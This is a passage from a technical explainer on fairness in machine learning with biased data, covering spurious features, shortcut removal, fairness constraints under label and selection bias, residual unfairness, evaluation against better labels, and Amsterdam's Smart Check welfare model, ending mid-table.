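|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1:** steady income (invariant) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Situation 1:** home ownership (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **Situation 2:** steady income (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| **Situation 2:** home ownership (invariant) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both situations, income and home ownership both match the outcome in 63.75% of the pooled records, only income matches in 11.25%, only home ownership in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The two datasets are statistically the same, so a learning algorithm will produce the same model from either. Whether the model uses income, home ownership or both, it relies on a spurious feature in at least one situation. If the bank had recorded the branch, an analyst could have seen which relationship changed. Lin and colleagues proved that for any such pooled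 dataset, another process with different invariant features could have generated the same data.

They demonstrated it with images of coloured digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape had a stable relationship with the label and its colour was the spurious feature. In the other, these roles were reversed. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
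|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the settings from a first model's behaviour | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which is told the true settings | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL worked on the first dataset because its assumption, that the first model relies mostly on the spurious feature, was true there. A researcher who tested it only on that dataset would think that it could find and remove unknown biases. DebiAN also makes assumptions, including that the labels are correct and that the classifier should perform equally well on the two groups DebiAN finds.

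Lin and colleagues suggest using additional information, such as the time or place of each record, to divide the data into settings. A bank therefore has good reason to keep the branch and date on every loan record. The method can work only if the spurious relationships change between settings. Even then, a stable relationship may be unfair. If every branch charged group B higher interest rates, the resulting extra defaults would appear at every branch and look like a reliable pattern.

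### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model uses in place of the intended ones. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed that removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Both were misleading in 20 of the 8,000 training pictures (0.25%).

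Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures like those in the training data. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both were misleading.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Resampling to balance backgrounds | No fall | 36.4 | 35.8 |
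| Resampling to balance objects | 60.2 | No fall | 62.4 |
| EIIL after one pass through the data | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL after two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| DebiAN | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

Balancing the backgrounds solved that problem but more than tripled the fall in accuracy caused by misleading objects. A developer who knew only about the backgrounds would have considered this a complete success. EIIL required no information about either shortcut, but which one it reduced depended on how long its first model trained. After one pass through the data, that model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. DebiAN made almost no difference.

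The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, apparently because carton factories put their names on product photos. When they added a similar watermark to the test pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models they tried, and by 26.7 points for one standard network. Larger models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

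Their own method, which trains a separate final layer for each shortcut, cut the falls on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires someone to list the shortcuts first. So does the method in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025), which needs labels for every known bias during training. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids particular known shortcuts.

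### Why it happens, and a search that starts from mistakes

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a total, and the answer is correct if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself contributes 1.5, and the background and the object each contribute 2 if they match the car and −2 if they are misleading.

| Picture | Total with both shortcuts | Total after removing the background shortcut |
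|---|---|---|
| Only the object is misleading | 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5 (correct) | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Both are misleading | 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5 (wrong) | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 (wrong) |

The background had been compensating for the misleading object, so removing the background turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never reduces accuracy in the worst group, although it can reduce accuracy in other groups. A developer needs to remove only enough shortcuts for the intended feature to outweigh the remaining ones combined.

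Experiments on photographs of birds showed the same pattern. The type of bird usually matched the background and often matched a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised the lowest accuracy in any group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Training it to ignore both shortcuts raised that lowest accuracy to 98.2%. In another test with eight shortcuts, removing four reduced accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

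Alavi also developed a method that uses a classifier's mistakes to find shortcuts. It compares pictures the classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, with those it gets right most confidently. Other AI models describe both sets and propose features that distinguish them, such as a forest background. The method then edits that feature in many pictures, leaving the main object alone, and checks whether the classifier's output changes more than it does after an irrelevant edit. If so, the method trains the classifier on the edited pictures.

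The results depended heavily on the quality of the edits:

| Test | Worst-group accuracy with standard training | With ready-made edits | With automatically generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land and water | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

For hair colour, the search identified gender as the shortcut but could not correct it. A check removed the direct edits to gender in one run, and the other two runs kept no edits at all. The check is necessary because bad edits can greatly reduce accuracy. When the network learned to ignore only the background and 5% of the edited pictures contained the wrong type of bird, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

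The method gives a statistical upper limit on the model's error rate after a change in the features the method edits. It gives no such limit for features that no person or machine has proposed to edit, and Alavi points out that Lin and colleagues' result shows no method that relies on observed data alone can give one.

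## Choosing a mitigation method by what it assumes

The right correction for a suspected error in the data depends on how the error arose. Requiring equal opportunity during training can undo some errors completely. With others, it leaves the model unfair to the group the data already disadvantaged, and it can even make a fair model unfair.

### When a fairness constraint undoes the bias

A fairness constraint usually reduces accuracy because it rules out some classifiers. But Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, pointed out that a constraint can increase accuracy when the records are wrong, because the classifier that best fits faulty records may be a bad one, which the constraint can rule out.

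In Blum and Stangl's model, group A's records are correct and group B's contain errors. The best classifier is the one that makes the fewest mistakes about the true outcomes, given the available features, and it may apply a different rule to each group. Blum and Stangl assume that this classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same probability $\eta$, below one half, of being wrong about any person in either group. Together, these assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates.

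Group B's data can then be biased in two ways. In under-representation, every positive person in B has the same chance of being left out of the data. In mislabelling, every such person has the same chance of being recorded as negative.

Suppose each group has 900 people, the best classifier selects half of each, and $\eta$ is one third. The table shows what the records would contain.

| | Group A | Group B with two thirds of positives missing | Group B with one third of positives mislabelled |
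|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier selects (positive / negative) | 300 / 150 | 100 / 150 | 200 / 250 |
| Best classifier rejects (positive / negative) | 150 / 300 | 50 / 300 | 100 / 350 |
| Its measured true positive rate | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Its measured false positive rate | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Its measured errors | 300 | 200 | 350 |
| Measured errors if a model rejects everyone | 450 | 150 | 300 |

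The middle column is an example that Blum and Stangl illustrate in a figure. Two thirds of the people the best classifier selects are positive. When two thirds of those positives drop out, the positives fall to 2/9 of the original group while the negatives stay at 3/9, so the negatives are in the majority. Ordinary training minimizes errors on the records, so the trained model rejects everyone in group B, which produces 150 errors instead of 200.

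Equal opportunity prevents this because a model that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in A too. Compared with the best classifier, rejecting everyone makes 50 fewer errors in B but 150 more in A, for a total of 600 errors on the two groups' records instead of 500. Constrained training therefore finds the best classifier even though the records are badly biased.

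The theorem covers any mixture of the two errors, and also allows negatives from group B to go missing. Let $r$ be group B's share of the population, $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ the probabilities that a positive and a negative person from B stay in the data, and $\nu$ the probability that a remaining positive is mislabelled. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)\beta_+ - \eta\beta_-\right] > 0$$

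$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta(1-2\nu)\beta_+\right] > 0$$

The first condition means that the best classifier makes fewer measured errors than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. Blum and Stangl proved that if both conditions hold, no other classifier that satisfies equal opportunity makes fewer measured errors than the best one. In both biased columns of the table, the first condition becomes $(1-r)/3 - r/9 > 0$, which is true as long as group B makes up less than three quarters of the population, because the correct records of group A have to outweigh the faulty ones. If B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, the theorem holds however many of B's positives are missing or mislabelled, as long as some are recorded correctly.

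### Why equalized odds and reweighing are less reliable

The best classifier's measured true positive rate is 67% in every column of the table because random dropout and random mislabelling both leave a random sample of group B's actual positives in the data, labelled as positive.

Mislabelling does, however, raise the measured false positive rate, from 33% to 42%. It moves 150 positive people into the recorded negatives, and the best classifier selects 100 of them. These 100 correct decisions then count as mistakes, so a developer who requires equalized odds would rule out the best classifier. This problem does not arise when positive people are missing from the data rather than mislabelled, because B's recorded negatives are then all truly negative.

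Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found the same pattern for a firm that sets a score threshold for each group. If earlier assessors recorded a fixed share of group B's qualified people as unqualified at every score, thresholds that satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity on the records satisfy the same criterion on the true outcomes, but thresholds that equalise false positive rates do not. If assessors instead randomly recorded unqualified members of group A as qualified, the measured false positive rate is reliable but the measured true positive rate is not. Before choosing a metric, a developer therefore needs to know which mistakes the assessors made.

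Demographic parity does not use labels, so only dropout distorts it. In the middle column, the best classifier selects 250 of the 600 people who remain, or 42%, compared with 50% in group A.

Reweighing can recover the best classifier without any constraint. In the right-hand column, group B has one recorded positive for every two negatives, while group A has equal numbers of each, so each positive in B gets double weight. The people in B whom the best classifier selects then have a weighted count of 400 positives to 250 negatives, and those it rejects have 200 to 350. Ordinary training on the weighted records would therefore select the first set of people and reject the second, as the best classifier does.

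But reweighing depends on the gap between base rates, and two errors can cancel out in that gap. In an example from Blum and Stangl, worked out here for 800 people in group B, 200 are positive and 600 negative. Two thirds of the negatives are missing from the records, and half of the positives are mislabelled as negative, so the records contain 100 positives and 300 negatives. The base rate is still 25%, the same as in group A, so reweighing changes nothing. If slightly more positives were mislabelled, ordinary training would reject all of group B. Training with an equal opportunity constraint still finds the best classifier here.

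### How much depends on the conditions

Equal base rates are the condition most likely to fail. Suppose the best classifier selects only 300 of group B's 900 people, and is still wrong about a third of those it selects and a third of those it rejects. It selects 200 of the group's 400 positives, a true positive rate of 50%, compared with 67% in group A. This classifier would violate equal opportunity even on perfect records, so training constrained to satisfy equal opportunity cannot find it. A developer might still want equal opportunity for reasons of justice, but could not defend it as a way to correct the data.

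The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated how much is enough. They removed positive people from a minority that made up 20% of the population, trained a simple model with seven parameters under equalized odds, and counted how often its decisions matched those of the best classifier:

| Training records | Average agreement with the best classifier |
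|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 3,000 records, ordinary training did better than constrained training when no more than 20% of the minority's positives were missing. The constraint therefore helps least when the dataset and the bias are both modest, which is common. The simulated outcomes were so noisy that even the best classifier was wrong 40% of the time. With less noisy data, constrained training would probably need fewer records to outperform ordinary training.

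Akpinar and colleagues then violated the other conditions, keeping the training set at 30,000 records. With base rates of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the model agreed with the best classifier on only 42% of the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Agreement in the minority also fell when label noise differed between the groups, in either direction. When all the conditions held, group thresholds and constrained training gave similar results. When the conditions failed, constrained training sometimes did better because it could trade a little fairness for accuracy.

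Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that some of the conditions can be relaxed. The share of mistakes can vary from one kind of person to another if it never exceeds a limit below one half and the base rates remain equal. They also proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting, and derived conditions for demographic parity, which match those for equal opportunity when mislabelling is the only error.

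Their proof also shows why the method works. Random dropout and mislabelling change the recorded probability that a person in group B is positive, but people in the group with higher true probabilities still have higher recorded ones. The best fair classifier needs only the correct ranking of each group and the correct threshold to apply to it. For group B, the ranking can still be learned from the records, and the threshold comes from the link to group A.

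Other results in the paper apply to data without the evenly spread mistakes. When a classifier can leave uncertain cases to a person, training it under equal opportunity recovers the right decisions for the remaining cases if the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity on them. A similar result holds for any type of model if the best classifier is fair and small changes to the data would not alter it. Recovery can become impossible if the bias recurs over many rounds of data collection. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that these models of bias are too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

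### When the correction itself is unfair

The errors in much real data are not random. Loan officers, for example, turn away the creditworthy applicants who look risky to them, and they may be quicker to do so in one group. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when a developer equalises true positive rates using only the people whom an earlier policy let into the data, and calls the gap that remains in the target population residual unfairness.

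For example, suppose that each group has 500 creditworthy applicants, of whom 250 have strong applications and 250 borderline ones. The bank's officers approved all the strong applicants. They also approved 200 of the borderline ones in group A, but only 50 in group B. A new model selects only strong applicants, so its true positive rate is 50% in both groups. The bank can measure the rate only among past borrowers:

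| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured true positive rate | 250 of 450 (56%) | 250 of 300 (83%) |
| Actual true positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| Measured rate after correction | 83% | 83% |
| Actual rate after correction | 81% | 50% |

The model appears to favour group B, so the developer has it also accept five in eight of group A's borderline applicants, which makes the measured rates equal. But the model was already fair, and the correction creates an actual gap of 31 percentage points. Making the model stricter with group B would also have equalised the measured rates and harmed group B.

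Kallus and Zhou express the remaining gap as a difference between two measurement errors. For each group $g$, let $\Delta_g$ be the true positive rate in the target population minus the rate in the data. If the rates in the data are equal, then

$$\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B = \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

In the example, $\Delta_A$ is about −2 points and $\Delta_B$ about −33, which gives the gap of 31. The model looks better than it is for both groups, but much more so for group B. A developer can therefore tolerate a biased sample if the bias affects both groups' measured rates equally.

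The cause is "disparate benefit of the doubt". In its strong form, group A's creditworthy borrowers in the data have lower scores than A's creditworthy applicants as a whole, while group B's creditworthy borrowers have higher scores than B's creditworthy applicants as a whole. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on such data never favours group B, and it disadvantages B for at least some thresholds. This form is probably rare in lending, because a sensible lender prefers high scores in every group. In the weak form, the lender screens both groups but screens B more harshly. Group B is then still worse off if $\Delta_A$ exceeds $\Delta_B$ at every pair of thresholds the developer might choose.

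They simulated the weak form with 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group that on average had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments. Both features helped predict repayment and had influenced earlier loan approvals. Equalizing the two groups' measured true positive rates at any level between 58% and 95% disadvantaged the group that was already worse off. For any threshold in the advantaged group, the biased data led to a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than the full data did.

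Residual unfairness can also fall on the other group. Kallus and Zhou compared people above and below the median age of about 32 in records of credit card holders. Equalising the measured rates disadvantaged younger people over a range of thresholds when those with the lowest incomes were removed from the data, but disadvantaged older people when those with the lowest income per dependent were removed instead. A developer who knows only that some poorer customers are missing cannot tell which age group the correction will harm.

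### Stop-and-frisk in New York

New York's stop-and-frisk programme let police stop, question and sometimes search people they suspected of a crime but did not have enough evidence to arrest. Police made around 600,000 stops in 2011, and about 90% produced no evidence of a crime. The stops were concentrated in certain precincts and racial groups, so the records are a poor sample of the city.

Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find nothing. They imagined police using it to decide whom to stop, and corrected it so that the same share of innocent people in each racial group would be targeted. They estimated these shares for the city's population by giving more weight to groups and precincts under-represented in the records.

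| Share of innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% |

Under both criteria, the rates are equal in the records, but in the city they are lowest for white people. The model corrected for equal opportunity is nearly twice as likely to target innocent white Hispanic people as innocent white people. Equalized odds produces smaller gaps in these rates, partly because it makes more decisions at random. But it misses an estimated 22% of white people who carry a weapon, compared with 12% of white Hispanic people who do.

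The city figures are estimates, because nobody searched the people whom police did not stop. Besides precinct and race, the model uses features such as 30 possible reasons for suspicion. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that these features were as common among residents as among the people stopped in the same precinct and racial group. This assumption is doubtful for reasons such as "furtive movement", which could stand in for race, as the judge in a lawsuit over the programme noted. The study is better evidence that equal rates in the stop records may not hold across the city than it is of the exact size of the gaps.

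### Which people the errors affect

Blum and Stangl's theorem and Kallus and Zhou's results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about who is missing or mislabelled. In the running example, suppose again that 100 of group B's 500 qualified people are recorded as unqualified, and that the model selects 320 of the other 400. If it also selects 80 of the mislabelled 100, group B's true positive rate is 80%, the same as group A's. If it selects only 20 of them, it selects 340 of the 500, so the true positive rate is 68% and the residual unfairness is 12 points. The arithmetic is the same if the 100 people are absent from the data instead of mislabelled.

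If the errors are random among group B's qualified members, as Blum and Stangl assume, the model selects the overlooked members at the same rate as the others. Kallus and Zhou proved a similar result, that equalising the measured rates leaves no residual unfairness if a person's chance of being in the data depends only on their group. Prejudice is therefore easier to correct when it affects everyone in a group equally than when it affects some members more than others. If the assessors overlooked people with unusual careers, for example, the ranking within group B is wrong too, and lowering the group's threshold would mostly select other people before them.

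A developer can investigate this by rechecking some of the 600 people in group B recorded as unqualified. A random sample of 120 should contain about 20 misrecorded people. The model will have selected about 16 of them if the errors are random, but about 4 if it selects a fifth of the misrecorded people.

The records can sometimes rule out random errors without a recheck. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) derives properties that biased data must have if errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome. For example, if assessors misrecorded a random fifth of group B's qualified people as unqualified, then no kind of applicant in B can have a recorded qualification rate above 80%. If the records show a rate of 95% among group B applicants with a certain degree, the errors must be fewer or fall mainly on other applicants.

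Favier and colleagues recommend choosing a method by first stating what a fair world would look like and how the data came to differ from it. One could assume that in a fair world both groups would have equal base rates, or that people with the same features would have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group. Under the first assumption, the gap between 50% and 40% in the running example is evidence of error. Under the second, it could come from real differences in the features, and removing it might make the model less accurate.

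In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more likely to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same conduct. Suitable weights for each nationality could correct this imbalance if the chance of a report depended only on nationality and actual fraud, but not if it also depended on neighbourhood or appearance.

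### What each method takes as correct

Reweighing can also correct for who is in the data, by letting each recorded person stand for similar people who are missing. In the bank example, officers approved one in five of group B's creditworthy borderline applicants, so each one approved would count as five people. Each borderline borrower from group A would count as 1.25. The original model's measured true positive rate would then be 50% in both groups, which is the correct rate. Kallus and Zhou proved that such weights give the right rates if outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features. A bank needs rejected applicants' forms to calculate the weights.

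Other methods learn the weights from data believed to be accurate. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to training records that agree with a small reference set whose labels are assumed to be fair. At the higher of two levels of artificial label bias, one version of the method reduced the gap in equal opportunity from 19 to 5 points on one collection of face photos. On another collection, the gap was 31 points, compared with 29 for ordinary training. Where no reference set exists, the method uses another model's predictions and assumes that those are correct.

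Changing labels can correct errors that weights and thresholds cannot, but only if the right people are relabeled. The "massaging" method would relabel 50 borderline people in group B as qualified. If the assessors overlooked applicants with unusual careers, and the model gives those applicants low scores, few of them would be among the 50. The base rates would match, but most of the original errors would remain. The hospital study avoided this problem because it had a separate measurement of each patient's health, the number of chronic conditions, to use in place of medical cost.

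Collecting new data relies least on assumptions about the past. If a lender approves a random 100 of the 560 group B applicants its model rejects, it can estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of the 560 who would repay. Some of the 100 will default, which harms them as well as the lender.

A lender that instead predicts the missing outcomes has to control the errors in those predictions. Otherwise, a model trained to reduce the calculated difference between two groups' shares of qualified people can exploit those errors without reducing the true difference. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true difference is guaranteed to be at most ten percentage points if the calculated difference and the distortion added by the predictions are each at most five. Their algorithm also encourages the lender to vary whom it accepts, so that its records cover more kinds of people.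 In simulations based partly on real data, the algorithm was about as fair and profitable as a method with access to every true outcome.

| Method | What it takes as correct | What happens if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing by group and label | The groups have equal true base rates, and errors are random within each group | It removes real differences, or misses errors that cancel out in the base rates |
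| Reweighing to match the target population | People missing from the data have the same outcomes as recorded people with the same features | It gives extra weight to unrepresentative people, and the measured gap can still be wrong |
| Constrained training under equal opportunity | The recorded positives in each group are representative of the true positives | The measured rates match but the true rates differ, and a fair model can become unfair |
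| Constrained training under equalized odds | The recorded positives and the recorded negatives are both representative | It can rule out the best classifier by counting correct decisions as mistakes |
| Group thresholds | The model ranks people correctly within each group, and the measured error rates are right | The thresholds are in the wrong place, and moving them cannot repair a wrong ranking |
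| Changing the label | The new label is closer to the outcome that matters, in every group | The model learns the errors in the new label |
| Collecting new data | The new sample is random, its outcomes are accurate, and future applicants will be similar | The new records repeat the old bias or soon go out of date |

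## Testing a corrected model against better evidence

Developers usually test a corrected model on a held-out sample, which is data they set aside before training. This test measures how well the model works on new records of the same kind, but it cannot show whether the records are right, because whatever distorted the training records also distorted the held-out ones.

In the running example, suppose the assessors misrecorded 100 of group B's 500 qualified people as unqualified. One model predicts everyone's true outcome, while another copies the assessors, including their mistakes. When tested on held-out records with the same kind of mistakes, the copying model appears to get every answer right and treat the groups equally. The perfect model disagrees with 5% of the records. It also appears to have a false positive rate of 17% in group B and zero in group A, because the 100 people it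 rightly selects are recorded as unqualified. A developer who relies on this test will choose the copying model, which rejects a fifth of group B's qualified people.

A better test needs information that the same errors haven't affected. In rough order of strength, a developer can plant a known bias in clean data, use data with a second, more accurate set of labels, try the model at another site, have experts re-examine a random sample of cases, or run a live pilot. The first two mostly test a method, and the other three test the particular model.

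### Planting a known bias

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) began with student records in which men and women had nearly the same results. They treated these records as correct, then introduced known biases into copies of them. They trained models on the biased copies and scored each model twice, once on biased test records and once on the original versions of the same records.

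To create label bias, they lowered the scores of the disadvantaged group, here boys or men, before applying the pass mark:

$$S_b = S - \beta A s + N$$

$S$ is the original score, $A$ is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, $s$ is half the range of scores, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the severity of the bias. If marks run from 0 to 20 and $\beta$ is 0.2, each boy loses two marks on average, so a boy with 11 typically drops below the pass mark of 10.

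The researchers created selection bias in three ways. The first removed members of the disadvantaged group at random, which had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset. The second mostly removed the group's low scorers, as happens when less qualified women don't apply for jobs in male-dominated fields but similarly qualified men do. The third removed successful people from the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful people from the other group.

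The researchers tried eight corrections. The table gives their overall verdicts on five, based on the original records.

| Correction | Label bias | Low scorers missing from one group | Successes missing from one group, failures from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Nearly restored the original results | Nearly restored the original results |
| Massaging | Helped | Added much unfairness | Added much unfairness |
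| Dropping the protected attribute | Helped | Nearly restored the original results | Nearly restored the original results |
| Adjusting outputs for equalized odds | No help or harm | No help or harm | No help or harm |
| Changing uncertain decisions to reach demographic parity | Nearly restored the original results | Added much unfairness | Added much unfairness |

Massaging failed under selection bias because it changed some of the remaining labels, which were correct. When low scorers were missing, the disadvantaged group already looked better in the data than it was. Massaging increased this distortion because it can only raise that group's labels and lower the other group's.

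Dropping the protected attribute worked well here because the original results barely depended on sex. Legast and colleagues expect it to do worse when other features are more closely correlated with the attribute, which is the usual objection to this method. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a lending example with errors deliberately added to the labels, where only dropping the attribute and adjusting the outputs for demographic parity worked.

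Testing on the damaged records often gave the opposite ranking to testing on the originals. In one dataset, men made up 82% of the students, so label bias affected most of the records. The two corrections that did best on the original labels looked poor on the damaged ones. Massaging, dropping the attribute and adjusting for equalized odds looked good on the damaged labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the originals. With selection bias, a near-zero gap in selection rates on the damaged records indicated an unfair model. Legast and colleagues found no reliable way to work out the true result from the damaged one.

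Several corrections improved both fairness and accuracy on the original records, which fits Blum and Stangl's point that a fairness constraint can increase accuracy when the records are wrong.

The weakness of planted bias is that the researcher decides what the errors look like. Lenders (2024) warns in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that developers may simulate the same kind of discrimination their method assumes and so get overly optimistic results. Planted errors also tend to depend only on a person's group, or on group and score, whereas a prejudiced assessor may react to many other details.

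### Two sets of labels for the same people

Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected errors made by real people. They started with records of 428 girls and 428 boys at high school, including whether each had passed an exam. They treated the exam result as the fairer label because every student had the chance to sit the exam, whereas job applicants who are not hired never get to show how well they would do the job. About 84% of the girls and 81% of the boys had passed.

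The biased label came from participants who had not seen the exams and ranked eight students at a time by expected performance. They knew eight facts about each student, such as sex, study time and alcohol consumption. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In a preliminary study, the researchers swapped the sex on otherwise identical profiles, and participants predicted lower grades for the male version of some profiles.

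The main version of the biased label records the bottom two of each eight as failing and the top two as passing, and keeps the real result for the middle four:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Recorded as passing in the biased data | 76% | 58% |
| Share of real passes recorded as passes | 85% | 70% |
| Share of real failures recorded as passes | 25% | 9% |

The errors followed stereotypes about sex and about good and bad students. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, 94 passed the exam but had a biased label of "fail". Boys made up 184 of the 272. These errors depend on the features, so they violate the condition under which equal opportunity recovers the best classifier.

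Lenders reports a test of four corrections on this data. The first two were massaging and the constrained training method of Agarwal and colleagues. The third, situation testing, compares each person's label with the labels of similar people from the other group and corrects labels that look discriminatory. The fourth, a "meta-fair" algorithm, builds the most accurate classifier it can within a fairness limit. The researchers trained a model with each correction on the biased labels, then tested the models on the real exam results of other students.

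Massaging and constrained training reduced the gap between boys' and girls' predicted pass rates, but they predicted the real results less accurately than an uncorrected model. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because more boys were predicted to pass, but not necessarily the ones who deserved to. Both methods would have looked effective if they had been tested against the biased labels. Situation testing did well when combined with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but its results varied with the type of model. The meta-fair algorithm was acceptably accurate but left a fairly large gap.

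This is stronger evidence than a test with planted bias, because the researchers didn't choose which students the participants would misjudge. But it is one small dataset, built so that half of its biased labels are the real results. The exam results may contain some bias too. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) reuse the data in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of ten methods, and note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

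Cleaner labels can also change what an audit finds. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) planted errors in training data for models that outline objects in images. Comparing the model with clean outlines showed the bias and its direction much more clearly than comparing it with the biased outlines, even at the most extreme level of bias. The two audits also reported opposite types of error. The model had learned to draw outlines that were too small, and only the comparison with complete outlines showed this.

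### Another site

Testing at another site changes the people, the equipment and usually the staff who make the labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested medical imaging models this way in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, using six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, along with skin and eye images. They found that models used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts to detect disease. Corrections closed much of the fairness gap on images from the original source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on images from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to remain fairer in new settings. A hospital should therefore not assume that the correction that leaves the smallest gap at the developer's site will also leave the smallest gap among the hospital's own patients.

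Testing a model at a second site helps only if that site doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. If another US health system had tested the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied against medical costs, it would probably have confirmed that the algorithm was well calibrated.

### A random sample examined afresh

A more direct test is to have experts determine the outcome again for a random sample of the model's cases. They shouldn't know the model's output or the original label, since either could influence them. The sample must include people the model did not select.

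Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 benefit applications as likely to contain errors. Reviewers examine 200 of the flagged applications and find errors in 80. They also examine 400 of the unflagged applications and find errors in 8. This suggests that about 400 flagged applications and 180 unflagged ones contain errors, so the model catches about 400 of 580, or 69%. If the reviewers had examined only flagged applications, they could have estimated that 40% of the flags were right, but not how many errors the model missed.

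The estimate of 180 comes from eight cases. Allowing for chance, the model could be catching from about 53% to 84% of the errors, and the uncertainty is greater for each ethnic group separately. When errors are rare, a useful comparison between groups may require thousands of reviews.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a corrected model first on past cases and then in a live pilot. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found something, and less bias.

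The city let journalists examine the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Lighthouse's own analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the full story, which Lighthouse reported with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city acknowledged that the label was open to interpretation. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model's design let staff see how each input affected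 the score, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

**The measure of fairness.** The city wanted each group to bear the same burden of unnecessary investigations. It therefore compared the number of people wrongly flagged in each group with the size of the whole group. This is not the same as the false positive rate, which counts only people with nothing to investigate. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show the difference:

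| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
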